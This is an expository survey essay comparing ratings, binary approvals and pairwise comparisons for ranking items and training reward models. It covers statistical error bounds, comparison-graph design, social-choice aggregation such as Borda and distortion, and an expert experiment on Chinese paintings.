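Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$. The best and worst possible items are $2B$ apart, so $\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)$ is the chance that the best one wins a comparison between them. When this chance is near one half, $\kappa$ is close to its maximum of ¼, and when it is near one, $\kappa$ is close to zero. The limits are then far apart, because we learn little about the size of the gap from a comparison that always has the same result.

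The error in both formats depends on $n/N$ in the same way, so a format that is better with 1,000 answers is still better with 100,000, as long as both surveys are large enough for the theorem to apply. A developer can therefore choose between formats by measuring the noise in each. Shah and colleagues recommend a small pilot on items whose true values are known.

However, the theorem rarely shows which format is better. With $B$ and $\sigma_o$ both equal to 1, $\kappa$ is about 0.022, and the upper limit is more than 500 million times the lower one. Comparisons are then guaranteed to be better only if a score is about 100 times as noisy as a comparison.

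The paper doesn't give a sharper threshold, but one follows from standard statistical theory if the items are closely matched and every pair gets the same large number of votes. The squared error for comparisons is then about $\frac{\pi}{4}\sigma_o^2\,n/N$, so they give a better estimate than scores when $\sigma_o$ is less than 1.13 times $\sigma_c$. When $\sigma_o/\sigma_c$ is between 1.13 and 1.41, direct comparisons contain fewer errors than converted scores, but averaging the scores still gives the better estimate. The calculation assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. When they don't, the threshold rises, which favours comparisons.

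The researchers' own data show some of this. In the only three tasks that were suitable, they repeatedly drew five workers from each group, fitted a model to each set of answers and compared the estimates with the truth.

| Task | Squared error, comparing / scoring | Pairs in the wrong order, comparing / scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 / 0.350 | 36% / 44% |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 / 0.330 | 23% / 46% |
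| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 / 0.508 | 24% / 35% |

The last column converts the paper's rank correlations into the share of pairs that the estimates put in the wrong order, which is closer to test error. Comparisons did better than scores on that measure in all three tasks. On squared error, scores were level with comparisons for spelling, where the difference is far smaller than the variation between draws of five workers, and scores did worse in the other two tasks.

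The result for distances is puzzling. The revised table shows individual workers' scores ordering 80% of pairs correctly, but the pooled estimate from five workers orders only 54% correctly, hardly better than guessing. That fits the original error of 46% much better than the revised 20%. A few wildly wrong guesses can distort an average, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but the distance task is a poor basis for judging the size of the advantage.

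### Yes-rates and win rates

In the four-format experiment, binary ratings predicted groups well and comparisons predicted them badly. A simple model, which comes from none of these papers, gives an idea of when to expect this. Each item has a true quality $q$, which varies between items with variance $s^2$. Whenever someone judges an item, their impression is $q$ plus noise with variance 1. People's thresholds for saying yes vary with variance $t^2$, and a different random set of people judges each item.

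A person says yes when the impression is above their threshold, so the expected share of yes answers depends on the noise and the thresholds together. In a comparison, thresholds play no part, but there are two noisy impressions and an opponent of random quality:

$$P(\text{yes})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{q}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}\right), \qquad P(\text{win})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{q}{\sqrt{2+s^2}}\right)$$

The larger the number under the root, the less a difference in quality changes the rate. To get a signal-to-noise ratio, we take the change in the rate for an item one standard deviation above average and divide it by the random error in the rate. For items near the middle, with $m$ ratings or $k$ comparisons per item, this gives

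$$\text{SNR}_{\text{yes}}=s\sqrt{\frac{2m}{\pi(1+t^2)}}, \qquad \text{SNR}_{\text{win}}=s\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi(2+s^2)}}$$

Each comparison involves two items, so the same number of questions gives each item twice as many comparisons as ratings ($k=2m$). The yes-rate then has the higher ratio only if the variance of people's thresholds, $t^2$, is less than half the variance of the items' quality, $s^2$.

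With $s=1$ and the numbers from the four-format experiment, 37 ratings or 74 comparisons per item, the ratios are as follows.

| Method | Same threshold for everyone ($t=0$) | Varied thresholds ($t=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-rate, different people for each item | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Yes-rate, each person rates 80 of the 100 items | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Raw win rate | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Fitted Thurstone model | about 4.5 | about 4.5 |

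The second row matches the experiment more closely than the first. A lenient person who rates every item raises every yes-rate by a similar amount and hardly affects the order. Differences in people's thresholds distort the order mainly when one item happens to get lenient judges and another gets strict ones. When each person rates 80 of 100 items, any two items share most of their judges, so much of this distortion disappears. In a survey where each person answers only eight questions, two items share few judges, so the first row is the closer match.

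The raw win rate depends instead on luck in the opponents, which adds the $s^2$ under the root. A Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model corrects for the opponents' strength. If the opponents were nearly equal in quality, this correction would remove the $s^2$ and raise the ratio to 4.9, the same as for yes-rates with a common threshold. With random opponents, some contests are too one-sided to be informative, and the ratio is about 4.5. The gap between 4.0 and 4.5 is within the constant factor that Shah and Wainwright allow for raw win counts.

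These differences are small in terms of test error. A ratio of 4.9 means roughly 6.5% of pairs are in the wrong order, and a ratio of 3.4 means roughly 9%. The model can account for yes-rates doing slightly better than raw win rates, but not for a large gap after 80 questions each. The scoring of the missing pairs is a more likely cause of such a gap.

The model may also underestimate how well comparisons perform, since it assumes they carry the noise of two separate impressions. Results from the seven tasks suggest that people often do better than that when they see both items together. If seeing them together halved the noise variance of a comparison, the raw win rate would also reach 4.9.

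### Ratings without noise

Noise helps yes-rates in one respect, because it can separate items that would otherwise get the same rate. If people made no errors and all had the same threshold, everyone would say yes to the same items. Each item's yes-rate would then be either 0% or 100%, and the rates couldn't rank the items within either group.

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, study the case where people differ only in their thresholds. Everyone agrees on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes, but the researcher doesn't know who is strict and who is lenient. Ratings can separate two items only if someone's threshold lies between them. Such people are rare when the items are very similar, and the expected number of people needed for a perfect ranking is infinite, however few items there are. A nearly perfect ranking of $n$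 items needs a number of people proportional to $n^2$, whereas $n\log n$ well-chosen comparisons are enough to sort the items completely.

Most of the gap comes from correcting the last few errors in the ranking. When thresholds are spread in the same way as the items, the theorem gives a total remaining uncertainty of about $2n^2/m$ places for $n$ items and $m$ people. With 100 items and 1,000 people, that is 20 places, or a fifth of a place per item. Reducing the total to 2 takes 10,000 people. Villemaud and colleagues conclude that anyone who needs a fine ranking should ask for comparisons, but their formula shows that yes/no ratings are good enough for a rough one.

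Differences in how people use a scale cause similar trouble for longer scales. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk describe a widely used set of image-quality ratings that researchers collected in seven sessions, each covering one type of distortion. The scores from different sessions were not comparable, so people had to rate some images again to align the scales. Comparisons between images from different sessions would have linked the sessions directly.

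*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) shows that estimates based on scores can consistently beat those based only on rankings, even when each person distorts the scale in an arbitrary and unknown way. Suppose a strict judge would give the better of two essays 40 and the worse one 30, and a lenient judge would give them 90 and 80. Each judge reads one essay, assigned at random. Picking the essay with the higher score is right half the time, because the lenient judge's essay always wins. But the gap is 60 points when the lenient judge has the better essay and only 40 when the strict judge has it. If we instead pick the higher-scoring essay with a probability of 50% plus half a percentage point for every point of the gap, we are right 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, an average of 55%. The gain is small, and the paper leaves its size in realistic conditions as an open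 problem, but each judge's ranking would give no gain here, because each judge has scored only one essay.

### Which pairs to compare

A model can correct for the strength of the opposition only if comparisons link all the items. In a comparison graph, each item is a dot, and a line joins any two items that someone has compared. If the graph splits into two pieces, we can't tell whether the items in one are better than those in the other, however many more votes we collect on the same pairs. Shah and colleagues had to leave the task about people's ages out of their pooled analysis for this reason.

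Comparisons can connect every item in a survey and still give poor estimates of some differences. Suppose a survey arranges 100 items in a chain and compares each only with its neighbours. To find the difference between the first item and the last, we have to add up 99 estimated differences, along with their errors. With 3,680 comparisons in total, each neighbouring pair gets about 37. If every comparison is equally informative, the variance of the estimated difference between the first and last items is roughly 100 times what it would be with the same number of comparisons between random pairs.

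Shah and colleagues work out how the total squared error depends on the graph. When the survey compares every pair equally often, the error is proportional to $n^2/N$, the best rate possible. For a chain, it is at least proportional to $n^3/N$. The same holds for two dense clusters joined by a single line, which a film survey could produce by comparing comedies with comedies and dramas with dramas. Comparing each item with only a few others also achieves the best rate if those others are well scattered, as they tend to be when pairs are chosen at random. With eight comparison partners each, 100 items need 400 different pairs instead of 4,950. Comparing everything with one reference item achieves the best rate too, although by simple arithmetic it doubles the variance of the difference between two ordinary items.

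To test the theory, the researchers gave workers pairs to compare from one of five graphs, with 140 workers for each of three tasks. Comparing all pairs gave the most accurate estimates and the chain graph gave the least accurate, broadly as predicted. The researchers also conjectured an exact formula for how the graph determines the error. Lee and Courtade later proved one direction of it in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

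### Letting earlier answers choose the next pair

A survey can save many more questions if it chooses each pair based on the answers so far. To add an item to a list that is already in order, it can compare the new item with the middle one, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. Each answer halves the number of possible places. Sorting 100 items this way takes about $100\log_2 100$, or 664, comparisons. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) contrasts this with random selection, which has to cover almost all of the 4,950 pairs to find the exact order, because two items next to each other in the ranking beat and lose to all the same other items, and only a direct comparison can separate them.

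Jamieson and Nowak also show that an adaptive survey can find one person's ranking with far fewer questions. If the items lie on a map with $d$ dimensions and the person prefers items closer to their ideal point, ranking $n$ items takes slightly more than $d\log n$ comparisons on average. For 100 items on a two-dimensional map, that is on the order of a dozen questions. Matrix factorisation can build such a map from other people's answers, so this result is more relevant to individual prediction than to group rankings.

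People sometimes answer wrongly, and a single wrong answer can put an item in the wrong half of the list. Adaptive methods that allow for such errors therefore repeat close comparisons and stop asking about settled ones. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) analyses one case in which the number of comparisons needed for $n$ items grows as $n^2$ when they are chosen adaptively and as $n^3$ when they are not, ignoring logarithmic factors.

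*Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that chooses pairs by how much information each is expected to provide. It keeps an estimate of each item's score and the uncertainty in that estimate. For each possible pair, it calculates how much each result would change the estimates and weights those changes by how likely the results are. A comparison that one item is 95% certain to win can provide at most 0.29 bits, against 1 bit for an even one, so the algorithm tends to avoid obvious pairs. Asking only about close pairs could turn the graph of comparisons into a long chain or leave some items out, so the algorithm selects pairs in batches that each connect all the items. In tests on simulated and real image and video data, it produced more accurate scores than existing methods.

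When a survey mixes ratings with comparisons, a rule of this kind will select too many ratings if it rewards any reduction in uncertainty. A rating helps to establish how good the items are on average, which makes every item's score more certain but doesn't help to order them. Goldberger and Rudi report that they made this mistake at first, then designed their rule to ignore information about the average.

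Adaptive ranking doesn't always reduce the number of comparisons needed in practice. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compared an adaptive method with simple counting of wins on two datasets, using between 8 and 256 comparisons, and found almost no difference in accuracy. The adaptive method was so conservative that it left many pairs unresolved. The test measured the average error across all the items' Borda scores, which may hide an advantage in finding the best few. Counting was also faster, because different people can answer questions from a fixed list of pairs at the same time, while an adaptive method has to wait for answers before choosing the next pair.

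## What a group judgement requires from each answer

People disagree not only because their answers are noisy but also because they want different things. The models in the last section gave each item one true quality and treated all disagreement as noise, so more answers always brought the estimate closer to the truth. When people want different things, a survey can't recover the group's order until someone decides what it means for a group to prefer A to B. It could mean that most people would choose A over B, that A has the higher average rating, that more people find A acceptable, or that A has the higher Borda score, meaning it wins more often than B when each is compared with all the other items. These definitions often give the same order, but when they don't, the question format matters because it limits which of them a researcher can calculate.

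### Sixty mild preferences and forty strong ones

Suppose 100 people rate two chatbot responses, A and B, from 0 to 10. Sixty give A a 7 and B a 6, and the other forty give A a 3 and B an 8.

| Meaning of "the group prefers" | A | B | Winner | Formats that measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | 60% | 40% | A | Comparisons, or ratings converted into comparisons |
| Mean rating | 5.4 | 6.8 | B | Sliders and, more roughly, Likert ratings |
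| Approval rate, if everyone says yes at 5 or above | 60% | 100% | B | Binary ratings |

With only two items, the one with the higher Borda score is the majority's choice. B has the higher mean because forty preferences for B by five points outweigh sixty for A by one point. A developer who wants to win head-to-head votes should pick A, and one who wants the highest average satisfaction should pick B.

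The four-format experiment checked predictions against people's choices. By that standard, perfect slider ratings would have predicted B on this pair and been wrong on 60 of the 100 choices. Sliders still tied for best at predicting group judgements, which suggests that such pairs were uncommon among the streets, paintings and GIFs.

### How thresholds decide a binary result

The approval rates in the table depend on people's thresholds.

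| Everyone says yes at | Approve A | Approve B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or above | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 5 or above | 60 | 100 | B |
| 7 or above | 60 | 40 | A |
| 8 or above | 0 | 40 | B |

The winner changes twice across the rows, even though everyone's opinions stay the same. Asking whether a response was "acceptable" may therefore produce a different winner from asking whether it was "good".

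Varied thresholds make the result more stable. If people's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and are unrelated to their opinions, someone who rates a response 7 has a 70% chance of saying yes to it. The expected approval rates are then 54% for A and 68% for B, which are the mean ratings divided by ten. The share of yes answers in a large group therefore estimates how strongly people feel on average, even though a single yes doesn't show how strongly one person feels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe a similar result in voting theory: if each person votes for an option with a probability equal to its value to them, the vote counts estimate the options' total value.

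This may also explain why binary ratings did as well as sliders for groups in the four-format experiment. But real thresholds are unlikely to be so evenly spread. Villemaud and colleagues show that ranking errors grow when few thresholds fall in the range where many items lie. If nearly everyone's threshold is around 5, approval rates will barely separate the best responses from the merely good ones.

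### Why reward models follow the Borda order

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons from many people, without including who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that such a model ranks responses by their Borda scores. For example, a third response, C, gets a 2 from the sixty people who prefer A and a 5 from the forty who prefer B.

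| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from the 60 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Rating from the 40 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Share choosing it over A | – | 40% | 40% |
| Share choosing it over B | 60% | – | 0% |
| Share choosing it over C | 60% | 100% | – |
| Borda score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry score | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, yet B has the highest Borda score because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted model also ranks B first and predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

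In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that the fitted model ranks items in the same order as their Borda scores. Fitting raises an item's model score if the item wins more often than the model predicts and lowers it if the item wins less often. It stops when each item's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, which is its Borda score. Against the same opponents, a higher model score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two orders must match. The theorem assumes that pairs are drawn evenly, so no item has easier opponents.

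It also assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every response. Real reward models score every response with the same parameters, so changing one response's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model ranks one response below another even though every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one.

A small change in how developers prepare the data can also change the winner. Some developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label. The model then ranks responses by how many pairs they win, a method called the Copeland rule. Response A comes first under this rule.

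Removing C makes A the Borda winner too. The Marquis de Condorcet objected to Borda's rule in the eighteenth century because he thought votes about a third candidate should not affect the choice between two others. But C's position in the rankings gives some evidence of how strongly people feel. The forty place it between B and A, which suggests that they like A much less than B. Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, found that many people reason this way. They showed participants how five other people ranked options, such as ways of dividing up work tasks, and asked them to choose for those five. Few participants followed majority rule. Borda's rule was one of the two most common, and more than 60% used rules that favour compromise more strongly than Borda's.

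However, a third item can also be a poor measure of strength. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicate responses, which language models readily produce, can shift the scores. Twenty paraphrases of C would give comparisons with C far more weight, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

If the developers trained the model on ratings instead, using ordinary least-squares regression, it would learn each item's mean rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparisons rank items in the same order as their mean ratings when people's deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every item. Polarising items break this condition. In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students,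 but a minority needs the information to afford college. Training on comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which training on ratings could avoid.

### How much is lost when only the order is known

Distortion is the best possible average rating divided by the average rating of whatever a method picks. In the 60/40 example, picking A gives a distortion of 6.8/5.4, or 1.26. Compared with the best option, A is one point better for each of the sixty people and five points worse for each of the other forty. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), a survey of the field, traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein. Theorists usually study the worst case. Borda's rule can have infinite distortion even if people report their rankings without error, because someone who barely prefers A gives the same ranking as someone who strongly prefers it.

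Gölz and colleagues obtain better results by assuming that people choose less consistently when they care less. In their model, ratings run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model of their own ratings, where $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick the item they rate higher. When $\beta$ is 5, a person picks the higher-rated item 99% of the time if the ratings are 1 and 0, but only 62% if they differ by 0.1. The win rates therefore contain some information about how strongly people prefer one item to another.

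One comparison from each person doesn't provide enough information to identify the response with the highest mean rating. Suppose 20 people out of 100 rate one special response 1 and all the others 0, while the other 80 rate it 0 and all the others 0.1. With $\beta$ at 5, the special response wins 99% of its comparisons among the 20 and 38% among the 80, so it wins 50% overall. The other responses also win half the time against one another. Even an unlimited number of these comparisons can't show which response is special, although its mean rating is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08.

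These numbers illustrate the construction behind a general limit. With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The lowest worst-case distortion any method can guarantee is 1.08 when $\beta$ is 1 and 2.53 when $\beta$ is 5. At 2.53, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average. Picking the Borda winner has a higher worst-case distortion, which is at most the square of this limit, or 6.4 when $\beta$ is 5. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average, reaches the limit.

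In practice, developers also keep the trained chatbot close to the original model. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this growth to a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the original model tends to produce. Without the mismatch, RLHF's distortion is proportional to $\beta$, which is the best any method can do, up to a constant factor. This result considerably weakens the case against RLHF, but it doesn't remove the basic limit.

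Losses on real ratings seem to be much smaller than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person in the training data, always in favour of the coffee the person had rated higher, a setting where the theory gives no guarantee. Nash learning then chose a single mix of coffees for everyone. Across six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, the worst distortion averaged 1.28. A method that could serve each group a different mix reduced it to 1.08. Serving all four coffees equally often, which requires no learning, gave 1.12, so the least satisfied group did better with equal shares than with the single learned mix. The rules of the experiment kept every mix fairly close to equal shares, which limited how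 large the losses could be.

A researcher can also measure the strength of preferences without asking for ratings. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that, in its model, recording how long people take to choose is enough to recover the average and bring distortion down to 1. With one comparison per person, the data can't distinguish a group that is indifferent between two responses from one that is strongly and evenly split. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person reveal how preferences are distributed across the group, under mild conditions. Knowing the distribution also helps developers who don't want to maximise the mean. If one response is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the group and 1 to the rest, the means are equal, but a developer may prefer the first because nobody does badly.

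Yes/no questions can measure strength if they specify the threshold. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend public money. On a threshold ballot, they approve every project that is worth at least a given amount to them. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) lists worst-case results for $m$ projects. Distortion grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$ when people rank the projects, but no faster than $\log^2 m$ with the best kind of threshold ballot. Threshold ballots also did best in simulations, but they did not clearly outperform the other formats when *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023) tested them on people. People may find it hard to make the judgements a format requires, even if the format has a good theoretical guarantee.

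### The case against averaging ratings

All these calculations assume that one person's point is worth as much as another's. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded modern social choice theory, rejected this assumption. Ambuehl and Bernheim quote his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". In the 60/40 example, the forty may use the whole scale, so their five-point gap may reflect no stronger feeling than the others' one-point gap.

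The 60/40 result holds even if the two groups use the scale quite differently. B keeps the higher mean unless a point from the forty is worth less than 0.3 of a point from the sixty. But most real averages are closer than 5.4 and 6.8, and a small difference in scale use could reverse their order. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because it gives weak and strong preferences the same weight.

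One common way to correct for differences in how people use a scale is to standardise each person's ratings by that person's mean and spread. Another is to stretch the ratings so that each person's lowest becomes 0 and highest becomes 1. A third is to replace each rating with the share of other items that the person rated lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that averaging these ranks gives the Borda score. The table shows the results of all three corrections for the same 100 people, first with only A and B and then with C added.

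| Treatment of ratings | A and B only | Winner | With C included | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 5.4, B 6.8 | B | A 5.4, B 6.8 | B |
| Standardised | A +0.20, B −0.20 | A | A +0.10, B +0.80 | B |
| Stretched from 0 to 1 | A 0.60, B 0.40 | A | A 0.60, B 0.88 | B |
| Share of other items rated lower | A 0.60, B 0.40 | A | A 0.60, B 0.70 | B |

With two items, all three treatments turn a slider survey into a majority vote. Each person's preferred item gets the same high score and the other gets the same low one, so a gap of one point counts the same as a gap of five. When C is included, the sixty's gap between A and B is again small relative to their gap between A and C, and B wins. C comes last for the group under every treatment, but including it still changes the winner. Condorcet's objection to Borda's rule therefore also applies to standardised sliders.

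Standardising restores the influence of the sixty if they gave the two responses similar ratings because they were cautious with the scale. But if they found the responses almost equally good, it exaggerates a slight preference. Having everyone rate a varied set of additional items would help to separate the two explanations, because a cautious person's ratings would be bunched together across the whole set. The test wouldn't be conclusive, since the ratings of people who care less about everything might be bunched together too.

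Ratings are also easy to exaggerate. If 16 of the sixty changed their ratings to 10 for A and 0 for B, A would have the higher mean. If all 100 people did the same for their favourites, A would average 6 and B 4, and the slider survey would become a majority vote. With two items, no one can make a comparison count for more than one vote. With more items, people can manipulate comparisons too, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. A's supporters could lower B's Borda score by pretending to prefer C to B, and 21 of them would be enough to put A first. Paid raters have little reason to misreport their preferences, but people affected by the result may have more.

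### Asking people to predict other people's answers

In the surprisingly popular method, each person gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. The method then picks the answer that was more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

Suppose researchers ask people whether São Paulo is the capital of Brazil, and 65% wrongly say yes. They expect 80% to agree. The other 35% know the capital is Brasília, but they also know the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say yes. On average, people predict that 23.5% will say no. The actual figure is 35%, so the method picks "no" because it is more common than expected. This works because people who know the right answer can often predict the popular wrong one, while people who are wrong don't expect much disagreement.

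In *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024) extended the method to long rankings. They recruited 432 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the populations of 36 countries, the box-office earnings of 36 films and the auction prices of 36 paintings. Ranking 36 items would be tedious, and predicting other people's rankings would be worse, so each question showed only five. These were spaced six places apart in the true order, and the sets overlapped so that the researchers could combine them. People picked the top item, picked a few top items without ordering them, or ranked all five. Most also predicted other people's answers in one of these forms. Each set of five items received 16 responses for each of the nine combinations of vote and prediction.

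The best version of the method corrected the order within each set of five before merging the sets. Its rankings were closer to the truth than those of standard voting rules, including Borda and Copeland, which used only the votes. The advantage was especially large for paintings, whose prices few people know. A statistical model fitted to the answers estimated the share of experts at below 20%. Picking the top two items without ordering them, and predicting other people's top two in the same way, was easier than giving full rankings for both and did not produce significantly worse results.

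Every question in the experiment had a correct answer, which experts could know and the majority could get wrong. The method might therefore suit judgements about whether a chatbot's response is factually accurate. This reasoning does not extend to questions of taste. If 40% of people prefer B and everyone expected 30%, B is surprisingly popular, but most of the group still prefers A.

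## Experiments in which people rate and compare the same items

Researchers can test which format produces better answers by having the same people rate and compare the same items, so that differences between people or materials can't explain the result. The seven Mechanical Turk tasks lacked this control because different workers did the scoring and the comparing. In most experiments with this control, people agree with one another somewhat more when they compare items than when they rate them. However, the comparisons have often had the advantage of more questions, more time or a later place in the session.

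### Fifteen experts and 150 Chinese paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these experiments in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, producing a dataset called PPAINT. They chose 50 flower-and-bird paintings, 50 landscapes and 50 figure paintings, and recruited five specialists in Chinese painting for each category. The experts scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, for a total of 3,750 ratings. After a two-day rest, the same experts compared pairs of these paintings on the same five qualities, with ties allowed. They judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category, for a total of 45,900 comparisons.

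The researchers then turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings. The ratings gave a ranking directly, though with many ties. For the comparisons, they used the Elo system from chess, which raises a painting's score when it wins and lowers it when it loses. Unexpected results change the scores more.

| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W, agreement among the five rankings | 0.795 | 0.697 |
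| Average correlation between two experts' rankings | 0.739 | 0.621 |
| Fleiss' kappa, agreement on the same 612 pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Correlation of one expert's ranking with the full panel's | 0.860 | 0.791 |
| Correlation of three experts' ranking with the full panel's | 0.947 | 0.910 |

Kendall's W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. For $m$ experts whose rankings have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another,

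$$W=\frac{1+(m-1)\,\bar r}{m}$$

so W and the average correlation express the same result in two ways. With five experts, W is 0.2 even when their rankings have nothing in common. Comparisons had the higher W in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the advantage tended to be larger for the more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

The last two rows of the table measure stability, or how much of the panel's ranking remains when most of the experts are removed. Zhao and colleagues say one expert's comparisons are comparable to three experts' ratings, but one expert's comparisons score 0.860, only slightly more than halfway from the 0.791 for one expert's ratings to the 0.910 for three experts' ratings. The figures are also high partly because each expert belongs to the panel. My formula implies that five experts with unrelated tastes would each still correlate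 at about 0.45 with their joint average. Each format's small panels are also compared only with the full panel in the same format, so a format that misled all five experts in the same way would look very stable.

### One rating against 24 comparisons

Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the format. But each expert rated a painting only once for each quality, while the same painting appeared in about 24 of that expert's comparisons. Random errors largely cancel over that many comparisons but can't in a single rating.

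Noise in single ratings could account for most of the gap in W, according to a rough calculation that isn't in the paper. The calculation assumes that the comparisons reveal each expert's true ranking almost perfectly, so that the experts' true rankings correlate at 0.74. Noise in single ratings would lower that figure to the observed 0.62 if an expert's ratings of the same paintings on two occasions correlated at 0.84. That level of consistency is realistic, since the comparable figure was 0.856 when students rated street images twice, ten days apart.

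The researchers ran two controls. The first used the same number of experts for both formats. The second, which they describe as equalising the number of judgements, converted the ratings into comparisons, so if an expert gave one painting a 4 and another a 3, the first painting won. This turned each expert's 50 ratings for a quality into 612 outcomes, to match the 612 real comparisons. However, the experts still answered 50 questions in the rating format and 612 in the comparison format.

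This control also doesn't equalise time. The 15 experts spent about 7 hours in total on the ratings and about 108 on the comparisons. In the time they spent rating, each expert could have compared about 40 pairs, with each painting appearing 1.6 times on average, as often as each item appeared in a worker's 80 comparisons in the four-format experiment. Zhao and colleagues could test the format more fairly by drawing 40 comparisons per expert from their data and recalculating W.

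The kappa figures are better evidence for the format, because they are calculated from individual comparisons and so aren't raised by averaging. Experts agreed more about a given pair when they compared the paintings directly than when they rated each one. Ties may explain part of this difference. If one expert rates two paintings 4 and 3 and another rates both 4, kappa counts this as a full disagreement, even though the experts don't contradict each other. At least one expert must have produced many ties, since 81% of their scores were either 1 or 5.

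*Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) is an older study in which the treatment of ties affects how the formats compare. Six Microsoft employees judged web pages found by 51 search queries. Overall, two assessors agreed on about 74% of direct comparisons, which didn't allow ties, and on about 64% of comparisons inferred from five-point ratings when a coin flip decided the ties. Direct comparisons would still have shown higher agreement if assessors had agreed on up to about 70% of the tied pairs, but ratings would have shown higher agreement if that figure was above 80%. Agreement that high is unlikely for pages of similar quality, so direct comparisons probably did have an advantage, though its size depends on how often assessors are assumed to agree on tied pairs.

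The order of the tasks also favoured comparisons in PPAINT. Every expert rated the paintings first, so they had already studied each one and thought about all five qualities before comparing them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity may have had an effect. They also gave experts some help with the ratings by showing them reference paintings for the different score levels.

Even if the whole advantage belongs to the format, it was expensive. The reliability of the average of $k$ experts is approximately

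$$R=\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Comparisons by five experts have a reliability of 0.93, and ratings by five experts have a reliability of 0.89. If the extra experts were similar to the original ones, nine raters per category would reach 0.94 in about 13 hours in total, instead of the 108 hours that five experts spent comparing. Comparisons make more sense in the unusual case where experts are scarce but their time is cheap.

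A format that produces more agreement also doesn't necessarily predict people's judgements better. Agreement helps in predicting a group's ranking, because fewer people are needed to estimate it. For predicting an individual's judgements, it could be a bad sign if the format leads people to rely on the same obvious features and ignore their own tastes. PPAINT contains the data to test directly how well ratings and comparisons predict an expert's held-out choices, but the study doesn't include this test.

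### Using ratings to fix the scale

Comparisons don't show where a painting belongs on a scale from 1 to 5, and no expert compared paintings from different categories, so Zhao and colleagues used some of the ratings to supply this information. For each category and quality, they looked for the two paintings at each of levels 2, 3 and 4 on which the experts' ratings differed least. They used these paintings, three to six per category and quality, as anchors, with target Elo scores 400 points apart from one level to the next.

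A computer then went through the comparisons 150 times, updating the scores. After each pass, it moved every anchor 15% of the way back to its target, so an anchor with a target of 1,500 that had drifted to 1,700 would return to 1,670. The other paintings found their positions by winning and losing against the anchors and one another. Finally, an S-shaped curve converted each Elo score $q$ into a mark between 1 and 5:

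$$\hat s = 1+\frac{4}{1+e^{-(aq+b)}}$$

The researchers chose $a$ and $b$ to fit the anchors' average ratings.

As a check, they repeated the process with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two methods' rankings correlated at 0.995, and their marks differed by an average of 0.16 points. Without anchors, the rankings still correlated at 0.999, but the marks differed by 0.28 points. The anchors therefore helped to set the scale of the marks but were hardly needed to rank the items.

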